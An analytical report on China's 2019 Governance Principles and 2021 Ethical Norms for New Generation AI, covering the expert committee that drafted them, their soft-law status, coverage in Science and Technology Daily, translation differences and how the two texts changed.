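# Science and Technology Daily and the Chinese expert committee's AI principles of 2019 and 2021

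## The committee, the ministry and the newspaper

The Governance Principles for New Generation AI (the Principles) and the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the Norms) are two Chinese documents, neither of them a law, on how people should develop, manage and use artificial intelligence. The Principles, subtitled "Develop Responsible AI", are eight short paragraphs published on 17 June 2019. The Norms are much longer and were published on 25 September 2021. Both came from the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the committee), a small panel of academics and company executives that China's Ministry of Science and Technology (the ministry) set up in early 2019.

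Committee members and officials explained the two texts in the Chinese press, including in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The ministry that backs the committee also oversees this newspaper.

### The 2017 plan

Both documents serve the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in 2017. The plan is best known for its aim of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also committed the government to an initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with a framework for security assessment, and to a comprehensive system by 2030, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a report by the Berlin research institute MERICS. (The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so "safety assessment" is an equally good translation.) The stated purpose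 was to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI". "Controllable" (可控) means that people can supervise a system, intervene in it and stop it, and the word recurs in later Chinese documents on AI.

The State Council also asked for research on the legal, ethical and social questions that AI raises, an ethical framework for human-machine collaboration, and codes of conduct for the people who research and design AI products. According to *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), the council reasoned that AI has social as well as technical attributes, and that the government has to manage both if people are to trust it. In 2018 President Xi Jinping called for the "healthy development" of AI through laws, ethics, institutional mechanisms and regulations.

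Besides ethics, another major goal of the plan was to modernise "social governance". The State Council wanted better public services, but also AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes", as quoted by MERICS. The government therefore ordered ethical norms for AI and a wider use of AI for watching the population in the same document. MERICS argues that China's leaders see no contradiction in this, because they rank stability and national security above individual privacy. That ranking matters for interpreting words like "safe" and "controllable" in the committee's texts.

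### The committee and its members

Sources disagree on whether the committee was created in February or March 2019. Its chairman, Xue Lan, dated it to March, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), a post in which the American think tank's DigiChina project published the Principles in English on the day of their release. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. The review by Wu, Huang Tiejun and colleagues gives only the year, although Huang sat on the committee.

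Both months could be right. The office that promotes the 2017 plan held its 2019 work conference on 15 February. A decision made around then, followed by a formal start in March, would explain the disagreement, but this is a guess, and the evidence supports only "early 2019".

*Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the date of that conference. The study is about a different panel that is easy to confuse with the committee. The Strategic Advisory Committee first met in November 2017. One of its members, Min Wanli, told a Chinese business newspaper that its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance on AI, above all on the growth of the AI industry. Xue Lan belonged to both panels. The government thus had expert advice on promoting AI for more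 than a year before it had a committee on AI governance.

The ministry gave the new committee two tasks: to research policy recommendations on AI governance, and to identify areas for international cooperation. It worked fast. In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that it was drafting principles, and in June it published them. Outsiders seem to have had some say. New America mentions that the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The same post names seven members:

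| Employer in June 2019 | Member |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Xue Lan (薛澜), chairman |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi (曾毅) |
| East China University of Political Science and Law | Gao Qiqi (高奇琦) |
| Peking University | Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) |
| Shanghai University | Li Renhan (李仁涵) |
| JD.com | Zhou Bowen (周伯文) |
| Megvii | Yin Qi (印奇) |

Five of the seven were academics, and none worked for a court, a regulator or a consumer group. The circle of people drafting such principles was also small. Zeng Yi, for example, led the ethics research centre of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy, backed by the ministry and the city of Beijing, had published its own Beijing AI Principles on 28 May 2019. MERICS credits Zeng with a leading role in drafting several of the main Chinese texts on AI ethics.

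The committee's two company members come from JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, and Megvii, which makes facial recognition software. MERICS takes their seats as proof that companies directly help formulate policy recommendations. There is a decent case for letting companies do so, because they would have to carry out whatever the committee wrote, and their engineers know which demands present technology can meet.

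The objection is that Zhou and Yin were helping to write rules of conduct for their own employers. This matters more than usual for Megvii because Chinese citizens have pushed back hardest against facial recognition. In a 2019 survey that MERICS cites, over 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy violations. The government oversees such firms and is often a major customer too. Megvii had its own ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. A list of names cannot show whether either executive softened any line of the Principles.

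### Advice, rules and laws

In his CGTN report, Liu introduced the committee as "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which greatly overstates its power. What an expert committee can do in China is easier to understand after looking at the bodies whose decisions are binding.

The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee make China's laws. The Standing Committee can create duties for everyone in the country and set consequences for breaking them. Its *中华人民共和国科学技术进步法* (2021), the December 2021 version of the Science and Technology Progress Law, has a chapter on legal liability.

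A ministry works below that level, but it can issue departmental rules (部门规章) and normative documents (规范性文件), and it can impose penalties. *科技部主动公开基本目录（2022年）* (2022), the science ministry's catalogue of the information it must publish, defines normative documents as texts other than departmental rules that affect the rights and duties of citizens and organisations, have general binding force and apply repeatedly over a set period. Under *科学技术部行政处罚实施办法* (2023), its rules on administrative penalties, the ministry imposes penalties within its legal powers, but its internal departments and affiliated institutions may not do so in their own name.

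The ministry's own departments cannot fine anyone in their own name, so a committee of seven outsiders with jobs elsewhere cannot either. The committee also lacked the standing of an office. *Ministry of Science and Technology 2019 Annual Budget* (2019) lists 17 internal agencies and 25 budget units, and *Ministry of Science and Technology 2022 Annual Budget* (2022) lists 17 and 23. The committee is on none of these lists. It could study, advise, draft and publish under its own name, but its influence depended on who chose to listen.

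Such a body produces soft law, meaning published rules of conduct that carry no legal penalty. A company that ignores these rules breaks no statute, and people it harms cannot sue on the basis of them. The body hopes that companies will comply anyway, either because they expect similar binding rules and would rather adapt early, or because they care about their reputation with customers and officials. It also hopes that legislators and ministries will later borrow the wording. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, reported for China Daily that experts expected the Principles to guide scientists and lawmakers. Soft law is quick to write and easy to revise, which is useful in a field that changes every few months, but its weakness is that compliance is voluntary.

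MERICS writes that the ministry "issued" the Principles and that an expert group drafted them, but the text itself, in New America's translation, has only the committee's name and the date at the foot. The ministry had the power to make a departmental rule, but it chose to let its experts publish the Principles instead.

Still, the ministry's sponsorship set the Principles apart from other soft law of the time. An industry alliance had released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in AI on 31 May 2019, three days after the Beijing AI Principles. The committee's Principles were the third such text in three weeks. Two years later, MERICS called them the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. It also stressed that companies and scholars take part in the discussion, but regulators ultimately set the rules.

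### Science and Technology Daily

The newspaper is older than the ministry in its present form. The paper's first president, Lin Zixin, recalled in Science and Technology Daily (2014) that the idea came from Tong Dalin, a former newspaperman. Tong, then a deputy head of the State Science and Technology Commission, the ministry's predecessor, had noticed that culture, education and the economy each had a national paper but science did not. The State Council approved the paper and gave it the rank of a vice-ministry. It first appeared on 1 January 1986 as 中国科技报 (China Science and Technology News) and took its present name a year later.

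A 2025 job advertisement in 科普时报, a popular-science paper and subsidiary of Science and Technology Daily, describes the publisher as a "public institution" of vice-ministerial rank under the ministry's supervision, and as a central mainstream outlet responsible for the Party's and the state's publicity on science and technology. Public institutions (事业单位) are bodies that Chinese government departments create and lead to provide services such as education or culture. They are not government agencies, their staff are not civil servants, and most receive at least some public funding.

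The ministry describes the relationship in the same way. Its 2019 and 2022 budgets both list supervising the newspaper among its official duties, using the verb 代管, "to manage on another's behalf". Neither budget lists the publisher among the ministry's budget units, so the publisher appears to be a separate institution that the ministry supervises rather than one of its departments.

In practice there has been little of the distance that this leaves between the two on paper. On the newspaper's thirtieth anniversary, in Science and Technology Daily (2016), its president signed his greeting with two titles, the first being member of the ministry's Party leadership group. The same page also carries a pledge to "rely closely on and serve" the authorities in charge of science. At the fortieth anniversary the science minister, Yin Hejun, read out a letter from Xi Jinping and then told the staff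 that he expected them to tell China's innovation stories well, raise society's confidence in innovation and reflect the voices of people who work in science. The newspaper's president, Wu Jing, promised in reply to uphold the truth and stay committed to facts, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026). In the letter, as quoted in Xinhua's *Xi Congratulates Science and Technology Daily on Its 40th Anniversary* (2026), Xi praises the newspaper for promoting the Party's theories and "interpreting sci-tech policies" before he mentions its reporting on scientific achievements.

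The Chinese edition is a daily for professionals. In 2016 the publisher said it was intended for government, industry, universities, research institutes and the users of technology. In a congratulatory note for the paper's fortieth anniversary, Simon (2026), an American specialist on Chinese science policy, listed its readers as scientists, educators, policy makers and international observers. Neither list is a measure of who actually reads it.

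According to Science and Technology Daily's *Telling China's Sci-tech Innovation Stories with Passion and Dedication* (2026), the English edition started on 1 July 2021 and had reached 223 issues by January 2026, roughly one a week. One of its editors' aims is to bring China's perspectives on "responsible AI governance" to foreign readers. The edition did not exist when the committee published the Principles in 2019, so foreigners who couldn't read Chinese read about them in China Daily, on CGTN or in translations such as DigiChina's. It was less than three months old when the Norms came out.

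Readers can largely trust Science and Technology Daily on the wording and dates of the ministry's own documents, and on how the ministry wants them understood. The paper is close to the ministry, has good access to its officials, and has every reason to report these things accurately. A front-page interview about a reform that gives researchers ownership of their inventions, published on 26 December 2024, shows the usual form of this coverage in another field (Science and Technology Daily, 2024). Asked how the reform was going, unnamed ministry officials said it had greatly improved results, and cited 40 pilot institutions and more than 4,000 inventions with rights assigned to the researchers. The interview is an excellent record of the ministry's position but much weaker evidence of whether the reform worked, because the ministry was assessing its own programme.

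Science and Technology Daily covers other ministries' rules in the same way. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reports on an AI ethics guideline from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments, and quotes one expert who called it an important improvement. The article mentions real problems in the companies concerned, such as incomplete standards and a shortage of professional tools, but only as problems that the guideline addresses. Nobody in it doubts that the guideline will work. A lack of criticism in the newspaper is therefore poor evidence that a policy had no critics.

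Readers also need to check the byline, because the newspaper's website carries agency copy alongside its own reporting. The site's story about Xi's letter, for example, is from Xinhua.

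## The eight principles of June 2019 and how they were explained

Drafting the Principles was the committee's main job for 2019, and the committee finished it in about four months. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the committee collected suggestions online, had experts discuss the text repeatedly and consulted "many parties". Zhang (2019) also mentions rounds of consultation in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, China Daily's report on the day of release. The ministry concluded that the text had broad consensus. This is hard to check, because the ministry's announcement does not include the number of suggestions, the names of the people consulted or the changes the committee made as a result.

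Two English versions appeared on the same day. New America published a close translation. China Daily's website published the other, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is credited to the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, another translation of the expert committee's name. The Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), where Zeng Yi works, reposted that version. The committee therefore probably wrote or approved it, although it differs from the Chinese text in several places.

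### Harmony, fairness and inclusion

The committee addressed the Principles to all parties involved in AI development. Many of the Chinese sentences have no grammatical subject, so readers often have to work out who should act.

Under "harmony and friendliness", everyone who develops AI should aim for the common well-being of humanity and follow human values and ethics. They should also protect society's security and people's rights and interests. The committee wants people to avoid misusing AI and wants abuse and malicious use banned, but it gives no examples of either and does not say who would enforce the ban.

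"Fairness and justice" is mostly a demand on the people who build AI products. They should eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage, from acquiring data and designing algorithms to putting the product to use, by improving technology and management. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI would not learn from this how to tell whether its system is biased.

"Inclusivity and sharing" is closer to economic policy. Under it, AI should save resources, help industries modernise and narrow the gaps between regions, and disadvantaged groups should get help adapting to it. An individual engineer can do little about this, so the demands fall mainly on governments and large companies. The committee also warns against data and platform monopolies, which is relevant to firms like JD.com, the employer of one committee member.

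### Privacy

The committee wants individuals' right to know and right to choose to be fully protected. It also wants limits and rules for how organisations collect, store, process and use personal information.

The most concrete demand is for better ways to withdraw consent. For example, a woman who lets an app use her photographs to train a facial recognition system should be able to withdraw that permission later. The committee did not specify whether the company would then only have to delete the photographs or would also have to retrain the system it built with them, which would cost far more.

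Wang (2019), writing for China Money Network, linked the release to rising privacy concerns in China and to questions about how state-owned and private companies collect and protect citizens' data. The committee's response is weaker than it first appears, because its strongest sentence opposes theft, tampering, leaks and other *illegal* collection or use of personal information, which the law already forbids. Only the general call for limits addresses collection that is lawful but excessive. The committee also does not mention government agencies as collectors of data, although the 2017 plan's goals included AI that could track the public's mood.

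### "Secure and controllable"

The Chinese title of the fifth principle is 安全可控. A translator into English has to decide whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". A self-driving car that fails to recognise a lorry is unsafe even if nobody has attacked it, whereas a car whose brakes a hacker can operate is insecure. New America writes "secure/safe" in the title but "security assessment" further down, and the China Daily text uses "safety" throughout this principle. The Chinese can cover both engineers looking for faults, which "safety assessment" suggests, and officials looking for threats, which "security assessment" suggests.

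The "harmony and friendliness" principle uses the same word in 社会安全, the security of society, which probably includes public order. The China Daily text has "social security", which most English speakers would take to mean pensions and benefits.

As New America pointed out, the industry alliance's draft pledge of 31 May used the phrase 安全可控 before the committee did.

The committee asks that AI systems become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. People should "gradually" become able to audit and supervise these systems, trace what they did and trust them. Developers should make the systems harder to interfere with and more robust, so that they keep working under unusual conditions. The committee also wants China to build the capacity to assess and manage AI safety.

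"Gradually" was a reasonable concession to the state of the technology. In 2019 nobody could fully explain the decisions of a large neural network, and a strict demand for explanations would have ruled out many of the best systems. But with no deadline or minimum standard, a company can claim to be making progress indefinitely. The committee also did not say what developers should do when a system fails an assessment, such as holding it back or switching it off, which is surprising in a principle about control.

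### Shared responsibility

The committee says that developers, users and other parties should have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and should strictly obey laws, ethical rules and technical standards. It also calls for an accountability mechanism that makes clear the responsibilities of developers, users and 受用者, an unusual word for people on the receiving end of a service. New America translates the word as "beneficiaries", and the China Daily text replaces it with "relevant parties". Giving responsibilities to recipients is odd, and the committee does not explain what theirs would be.

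Sharing responsibility makes sense because a developer cannot foresee every use of a product, and a user usually cannot inspect how it works. But someone still has to divide the responsibility, and the committee left that to a mechanism that did not yet exist. If a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumour, the software company, the hospital and the doctor all have some responsibility under this principle, and each can blame the other two.

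It was more definite about information, stating that people have a right to know about the possible risks and effects of applying AI and that the parties involved should tell them.

### Open collaboration and agile governance

"Open collaboration" is partly a message to other governments. The committee favours exchanges across disciplines and borders, and a broadly agreed international framework for AI governance. It adds the condition that countries fully respect one another's principles and practices. This would let China help write international rules without accepting foreign judgement of how it uses AI at home.

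Agile governance means making rules that change as the technology develops and its risks appear. The committee wants AI to develop in an innovative and orderly way while the people in charge find and resolve risks promptly. They should keep improving their technical tools and management, and apply the Principles throughout a product's life cycle. They should also respect the 规律 (natural regularities, not statutes) of AI development. As Zhang reported, committee member Li Renhan similarly told China Daily that regulation should steer AI in the right direction and "leave room for exploration and growth".

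The case for this approach, much like the case for soft law, is that it can keep up with AI. But companies find it hard to plan around rules that may soon change, and regulators who wait for risks to appear may act only after people have been hurt. The committee also does not define the regularities of AI development, so anyone who wants to delay a rule can argue that it fails to respect them.

### What the English versions change

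New America's translation mostly stays close to the Chinese. The China Daily text departs from it more often:

| Subject | Chinese text, literally | New America | China Daily text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for developing AI | respect human rights and interests (人类权益) | "human rights" | "human rights" |
| Bias and discrimination | eliminate | "eliminate" | eliminate "as much as possible" |
| Competition | open and orderly | "open and orderly" | "open and fair" |
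| Illegal use of personal data | oppose | "combat" | "strictly prohibited" |
| Sustainable development | economic, social and ecological | the same | adds the UN goals |
| Governance | improve the system | "perfect governance systems" | adds "adaptive and inclusive" and multiple stakeholders |

The usual Chinese term for human rights is 人权. The committee instead wrote 权益, which combines "rights" with "interests", and both English versions do translate it as "rights and interests" one paragraph later, under fairness. This matters because a human right is a claim that people can hold against their own government, while a government can more easily weigh an interest against other interests. The committee's choice of word was probably deliberate, since the Chinese government repeated almost the same clause, including 权益, in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

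Several of the China Daily changes would appeal to foreign readers, especially the UN goals and the term "multi-stakeholder", which in internet governance means giving companies and civil society a role alongside governments. The Chinese text has some of this idea, since under "open collaboration" the committee lists companies, social organisations and the public among those who should interact in governing AI. But only the English text describes engaging with them to improve the institutions themselves. Someone who read only the English would overestimate how much say the committee wanted to give outsiders. Another change is less flattering, because "as much as possible" makes the demand on bias weaker than it is in Chinese.

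### The sentence on "more advanced" AI

The Principles end with a sentence about the future. The committee calls for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能) and for efforts to anticipate them, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humankind. (A later Chinese reprint has "humankind", New America has "society" and the China Daily text has "human society", so there may have been two Chinese versions.)

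A very similar passage appears in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was Zeng Yi. The academy's page and Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) both date the release to 25 May, so New America's date of 28 May is probably a few days late. Under "long-term planning", the Beijing text encourages continued research on the potential dangers of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. The next sentence states the aim that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature".

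Both texts combine continuing research on potential risks with the hope that AI will always be beneficial, and Zeng worked on both. The committee therefore probably adapted the Beijing passage and removed the names. In the press that June, Zeng spoke about the subject only in general terms. He told CGTN, for instance, that "strategic research to predict the future" was necessary (Liu 2019).

One possible reason for the change is that many researchers in 2019 regarded AGI and superintelligence as speculation, and a committee looking for consensus had little to gain from arguing about them. The vaguer term also has the advantage of covering dangerous systems that fit neither label. But the committee didn't say what "more advanced" was relative to. It set no level of capability at which the research should begin or anyone should take precautions, and it assigned the work to nobody in particular.

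The committee's Principles also leave out the Beijing text's warning against a "malicious AI race" and its call for caution about applications that could have huge effects on employment. They do not mention dignity, freedom or autonomy, which Zeng and his fellow drafters had listed among the things that AI research should respect.

### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. The G20 (2019), which does include China, drew on them for its own principles, dated 9 June, eight days before the committee published. The G20 and the committee agree on much, including sustainable development, fairness, privacy, transparency, robustness and international cooperation. Both also want governments to adapt their rules as AI changes. The G20 text also uses the word "agile", but to describe a quick move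 from research to deployment.

The G20 principles and the committee's differ most in how they treat the individual. The G20 wants those who develop and operate AI to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", as well as labour rights. It also wants people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The committee's Principles let people learn about risks and withdraw their data, but give them no right to contest a decision. China had therefore agreed to an international text with stronger language on individual rights than the one its own experts published a week later. The G20 principles, however, do not mention the risks of more advanced AI.

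### What the committee and the ministry told the press

No Science and Technology Daily report of 17 or 18 June 2019 on the Principles appears to be readable online, so the explanations below come from other Chinese media.

Xue Lan mainly argued that AI was changing everything in society, from the economy to national security, and raising new problems. He listed data privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse, and gave the example of deepfakes, AI-made videos that viewers struggle to recognise as fake. In Xinhua's account, which China Economic Review summarised in *China issues AI governance principles*, he said the Principles should better coordinate AI's development with its governance.

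Zeng talked more about the rest of the world. He told China Daily that about 40 countries and international organisations had already published guidelines, and that it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation". He also gave Liu an example of what China could add: many companies took a "human-centric" approach, whereas China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. The Chinese government has since also adopted language like that of the companies, calling for a "people-centred" approach in its 2023 initiative. Zeng acknowledged that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, so the Principles would need to be supported by education.

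Xue also rejected the idea that China's AI had advanced quickly because of lax regulation. He told CGTN that China was making rapid progress in many fields and that its large economy gave people many opportunities to apply new technology. He added that the government paid so much attention to regulation because China was still a developing country with room for improvement. Li told China Daily that the progress also came from large data resources, many uses for AI, a high research output and strong government support.

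These causes are plausible, but they do not rule out lax regulation as another. Li's first cause may depend on it, since companies can gather more data where privacy rules are weak. Xue himself said a year later that Chinese AI companies should minimise their access to user data, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*.

Reporters went further than officials in linking the Principles to future laws. CGTN's reporter, Liu, told viewers that the Principles were "the basis for future legislation". Li said only that AI experts should work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules. Zhang Xu, deputy director of the ministry's strategic planning department, is quoted on the drafting and the consensus behind the text, but not on legislation, in the version of the Xinhua report that Technology Times carried. The committee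 next wrote the Norms of 2021, also soft law, to "refine and implement" the Principles, according to the text the ministry published.

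## The ethical norms of September 2021 and how they were explained

In the Norms, the committee expanded the eight short paragraphs of 2019 into 25 articles and grouped most of them by the kind of work people do with AI. Xue Lan presented the text in Beijing on 25 September 2021. China's Ministry of Science and Technology put it online the next afternoon, with a note that the committee had researched the subject, drafted the articles and asked for opinions. As in 2019, the ministry did not say whom the committee had consulted.

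### The release at the Zhongguancun Forum

Xue released the Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. They were one of five "major achievements" at its plenary session, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Five Major Innovation Achievements Released at 2021 ZGC Forum* (2021). Li (2021) reported for People's Daily Online that the other four were two rankings of the world's cities by research and innovation, a refrigerator that cools quantum computers to a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, and a superconducting chip that had held a quantum state for 503 microseconds. The organisers evidently saw the Norms as another product of Chinese innovation, though a code of ethics was an unusual item on such a list.

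Xue explained the choice in a short interview on the website of Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College (清华大学苏世民书院), where he is dean. One reason was that he considered the forum China's best-known event on innovation, so news of the Norms would spread furthest from there.

His other reason was the industry's own interest. He said that new technologies always bring some problems, and that small ones, if ignored, pile up until the whole of society opposes the technology and it cannot develop further. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together move AI forward. The Norms would give companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful one.

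This argument is a good one for an audience of technologists because it presents ethics as a way to protect their work. It is less useful when a company could harm a few people without causing a public outcry. The company's long-term interest may then not be enough to restrain it, and someone has to argue from the rights of the people harmed.

No Science and Technology Daily report on the Norms from 25 to 27 September 2021 seems to be available online, so it is unclear how the ministry's newspaper explained them or which experts it quoted. People's Daily Online mostly repeated the ministry's wording. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* emphasized users' rights and the government's campaign against large technology companies more. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told the newspaper that the Norms were "a clear message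 to tech giants" whose business depends on recommendation algorithms. That is plausible, since a user who can switch off the AI in an app can presumably switch off its recommendations, although the committee never mentions recommendation algorithms.

### How the 25 articles work

The committee wanted to build ethics into the whole life cycle of AI and to prevent problems such as bias, discrimination and leaks of private information. It addressed the Norms to individuals, companies and other organisations involved in four kinds of activity, each with its own chapter:

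| Chapter | Articles | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | 1–4 | Purpose, scope and six basic norms for everyone |
| Management | 5–9 | Planning, making policies and standards, allocating resources, supervision |
| Research and development | 10–13 | Scientific research, technology and product development |
| Supply | 14–17 | Production, operation and sales |
| Use | 18–22 | Buying, consuming and operating AI products |
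| Implementation | 23–25 | Interpretation, further rules and entry into force |

"Management" here mainly means the work of government. "Use" is broad enough to include both a hospital that buys diagnostic software and a teenager who plays with a photo filter.

Article 3 lists six basic norms for everyone in the four groups. The first, enhancing human well-being, calls on people to put humans first, respect human rights, follow the ethics of their country or region and give priority to the public interest. Here the committee used 人权, the term for human rights that it had not used in 2019. It therefore had no fixed objection to the term, which makes its earlier wording look less deliberate. The committee did not say what should happen when human rights and the public interest conflict, for example when a city wants facial recognition cameras that most residents like but some consider a violation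 of their rights.

Under fairness and justice, suppliers should help vulnerable people and offer them alternatives where necessary. A bank that replaces its counter staff with an AI system might keep one clerk for customers who cannot use it.

The committee's firmest sentence on privacy in 2019 had opposed only the illegal collection of personal data. In 2021 it also asked people to handle such data in a way that is lawful, legitimate, necessary and honest. A torch app, for example, may have a user's consent to collect her list of contacts, but it does not need the list. The same four conditions are in the Personal Information Protection Law, which China's legislature had passed in August 2021, so the committee was repeating a duty that would soon be binding.

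The norm on control is the most ambitious. Under it, humans should have full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time. AI should always remain under human control.

Under the norm on responsibility, humans are ultimately responsible for what AI does, so a company cannot blame its algorithm. The committee told developers, sellers and users not to evade responsibility, but it still did not explain how to divide it among them.

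Under the last norm, ethical literacy, people should learn about and discuss the ethics of AI, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks. It addresses the gap in engineers' training that Zeng Yi had acknowledged in 2019. The warning against exaggeration is harder to apply because experts disagree widely about the size of the risks, so each side can accuse the other of breaking the norm.

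### A chatbot under the Norms

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It sells the chatbot to a pharmacy chain, whose customers use it on their phones.

The company's engineers should obey the laws on data and make their data more complete, current, consistent and accurate. This is sensible, because a chatbot trained on old package leaflets may recommend a dose that doctors have since abandoned. But the committee set no error rate for the engineers to meet. They should also consider the needs of different users, such as old people who describe their symptoms in dialect, and try to avoid bias. They should make the chatbot more transparent and robust and "gradually" make it possible to verify, audit and predict what it does, but the committee set no deadline for this.

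The engineers should also review their own work and do no research that violates ethics. The committee does not specify who in the company should do the review, whether anyone outside should see the result, or whether a bad result should delay the launch.

The company's sales department has the clearest duties. It should tell customers that the product uses AI, state what the chatbot can and cannot do, and give them a simple way to leave the "AI mode". A customer can quickly check all of this. The Norms don't specify what she should get after leaving, which could be a human pharmacist or an empty screen. It is also somewhat unclear who must notify her, because the pharmacy chain is a user in buying the chatbot and a supplier in operating it for customers.

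Suppliers must not sell anything that fails to meet quality standards, but the committee does not name any standards. Suppliers should also monitor their systems, respond to complaints, and prepare for emergencies and for compensating losses. The committee does not specify who should pay, how much or how soon if, for example, a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a customer ends up in hospital. A company could therefore nominally meet the compensation requirement with a plan that offers every victim a token amount.

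Before using the chatbot, the pharmacy chain should assess its benefits and consider the interests of everyone affected. The chain should respect customers' right not to use the chatbot, which probably means they should still be able to ask a person. The assessment has no required form, and the chain doesn't have to show it to anyone.

The customer is also a user, because the committee counts consumption as use. She should therefore understand the chatbot's scope and negative effects, learn how to operate it and handle emergencies, and report any security flaws, gaps in the law or delays in regulation. The committee wrote the same duties for all users, and although they would be reasonable for the staff of a power station, they are a lot to ask of a customer with a headache.

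Finally, the official who supervises such products for the city should keep within clear limits to her power, follow proper procedures and respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety. She should monitor risks, have an early warning system and respond to the public's ethical concerns. She should also respect the way AI develops and not rush for quick results. The committee gave no threshold for action, so if pharmacists report ten wrong answers in a week, she can justify either a public warning under Article 8 or waiting longer under Article 5. The Norms also give her no new power to take the chatbot offline, so she needs another law or regulation to do that.

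### What changed after 2019

Several subjects moved, grew or disappeared between the two documents:

| Subject | Principles (2019) | Norms (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Agile governance | For all parties | For managers |
| Open cooperation | For all parties, with full respect for each country's practices | For managers, without that condition |
| Choice | Over personal data | Also over using AI at all |
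| Bias | "Eliminate" it | "Avoid" possible bias and strive for non-discrimination |
| Withdrawing consent to data use | Improve the means of doing so | No explicit mention |
| Education | About AI in general | Also about its ethics |
| More advanced AI | Study and anticipate its risks | No mention |

The change to agile governance is mostly an improvement. In 2019 the committee made it everybody's task, so no one in particular had to do it. Now it is the task of the people who write policies and allocate money, the ones who can change a rule. The article on international cooperation no longer contains the condition, but part of the idea remains in Article 3, where the committee asks people to follow national or regional ethics.

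Under Article 7, managers also must not use their power improperly to infringe the rights of people or companies, a duty that had no equivalent in the Principles. The article partly makes up for the committee's silence about government agencies in 2019, and it includes "freedom" and "dignity", which the Principles lacked. Its weakness is that officials would have to police themselves, since the committee named no court or other body to which a citizen could complain.

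The Principles, as China's Ministry of Science and Technology published them, mention the "right to choose" only under privacy. A person could choose what happened to her data but had no stated right to avoid AI. The rights to refuse a service and to leave an interaction are therefore new in the 2021 norms, and the committee made them more concrete in the chapters on supply and use.

The right to suspend a system is more puzzling, because the committee gave it to "humans" without specifying which ones. A customer should obviously be able to end her own conversation with the pharmacy's chatbot, but not switch it off for everybody else. The most natural reading is that this right belongs to the operator or the authorities. Article 17 supports this reading, because it provides that suppliers should be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law.

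The disappearance of withdrawal of consent is probably harmless, because the new Personal Information Protection Law gave people a right to withdraw it.

Dropping the sentence on more advanced AI is harder to justify. The ministry said the drafters had considered privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. People already had these problems with existing products, and a guide to everyday conduct may have seemed the wrong place to speculate about future ones. Some of the old sentence survives in Article 8, under which managers should study the potential risks of AI's development, and in the requirement that AI always remain under human control. An official already worried about AI far more capable than today's could cite either passage, but nothing in the Norms would lead an official who had never considered such AI to do so.

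Arcesati told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese state was thinking very seriously about long-term changes from AI, "from social alienation to existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival). She may well have been right about the state, but the Norms are weak evidence that it was thinking seriously about existential risks, because the committee had just removed the sentence that came closest to addressing them.

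### What the English versions change

Two English translations are widely used. One is CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The other comes from the website of Zeng's research centre, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reprints it as *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The two translations differ on the key sentence about control. The Chinese is 始终处于人类控制之下, literally "always under human control", and CSET translates it that way. The centre's version uses "meaningful human control", a term common in debates about autonomous weapons, where it usually means that a person has enough information, time and authority to make a real decision. Few people would say that a pharmacist who approves 300 chatbot answers an hour without reading them has meaningful control, even though she could reject any of them.

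The extra word therefore makes the demand much stricter. Some of the drafters may have intended this, since lecture slides hosted by TU Wien in Vienna list Zeng's centre as a contributor to the Norms. But Chinese companies and officials read the Chinese text, which doesn't contain the word, so foreigners should not assume that China has adopted the stricter standard.

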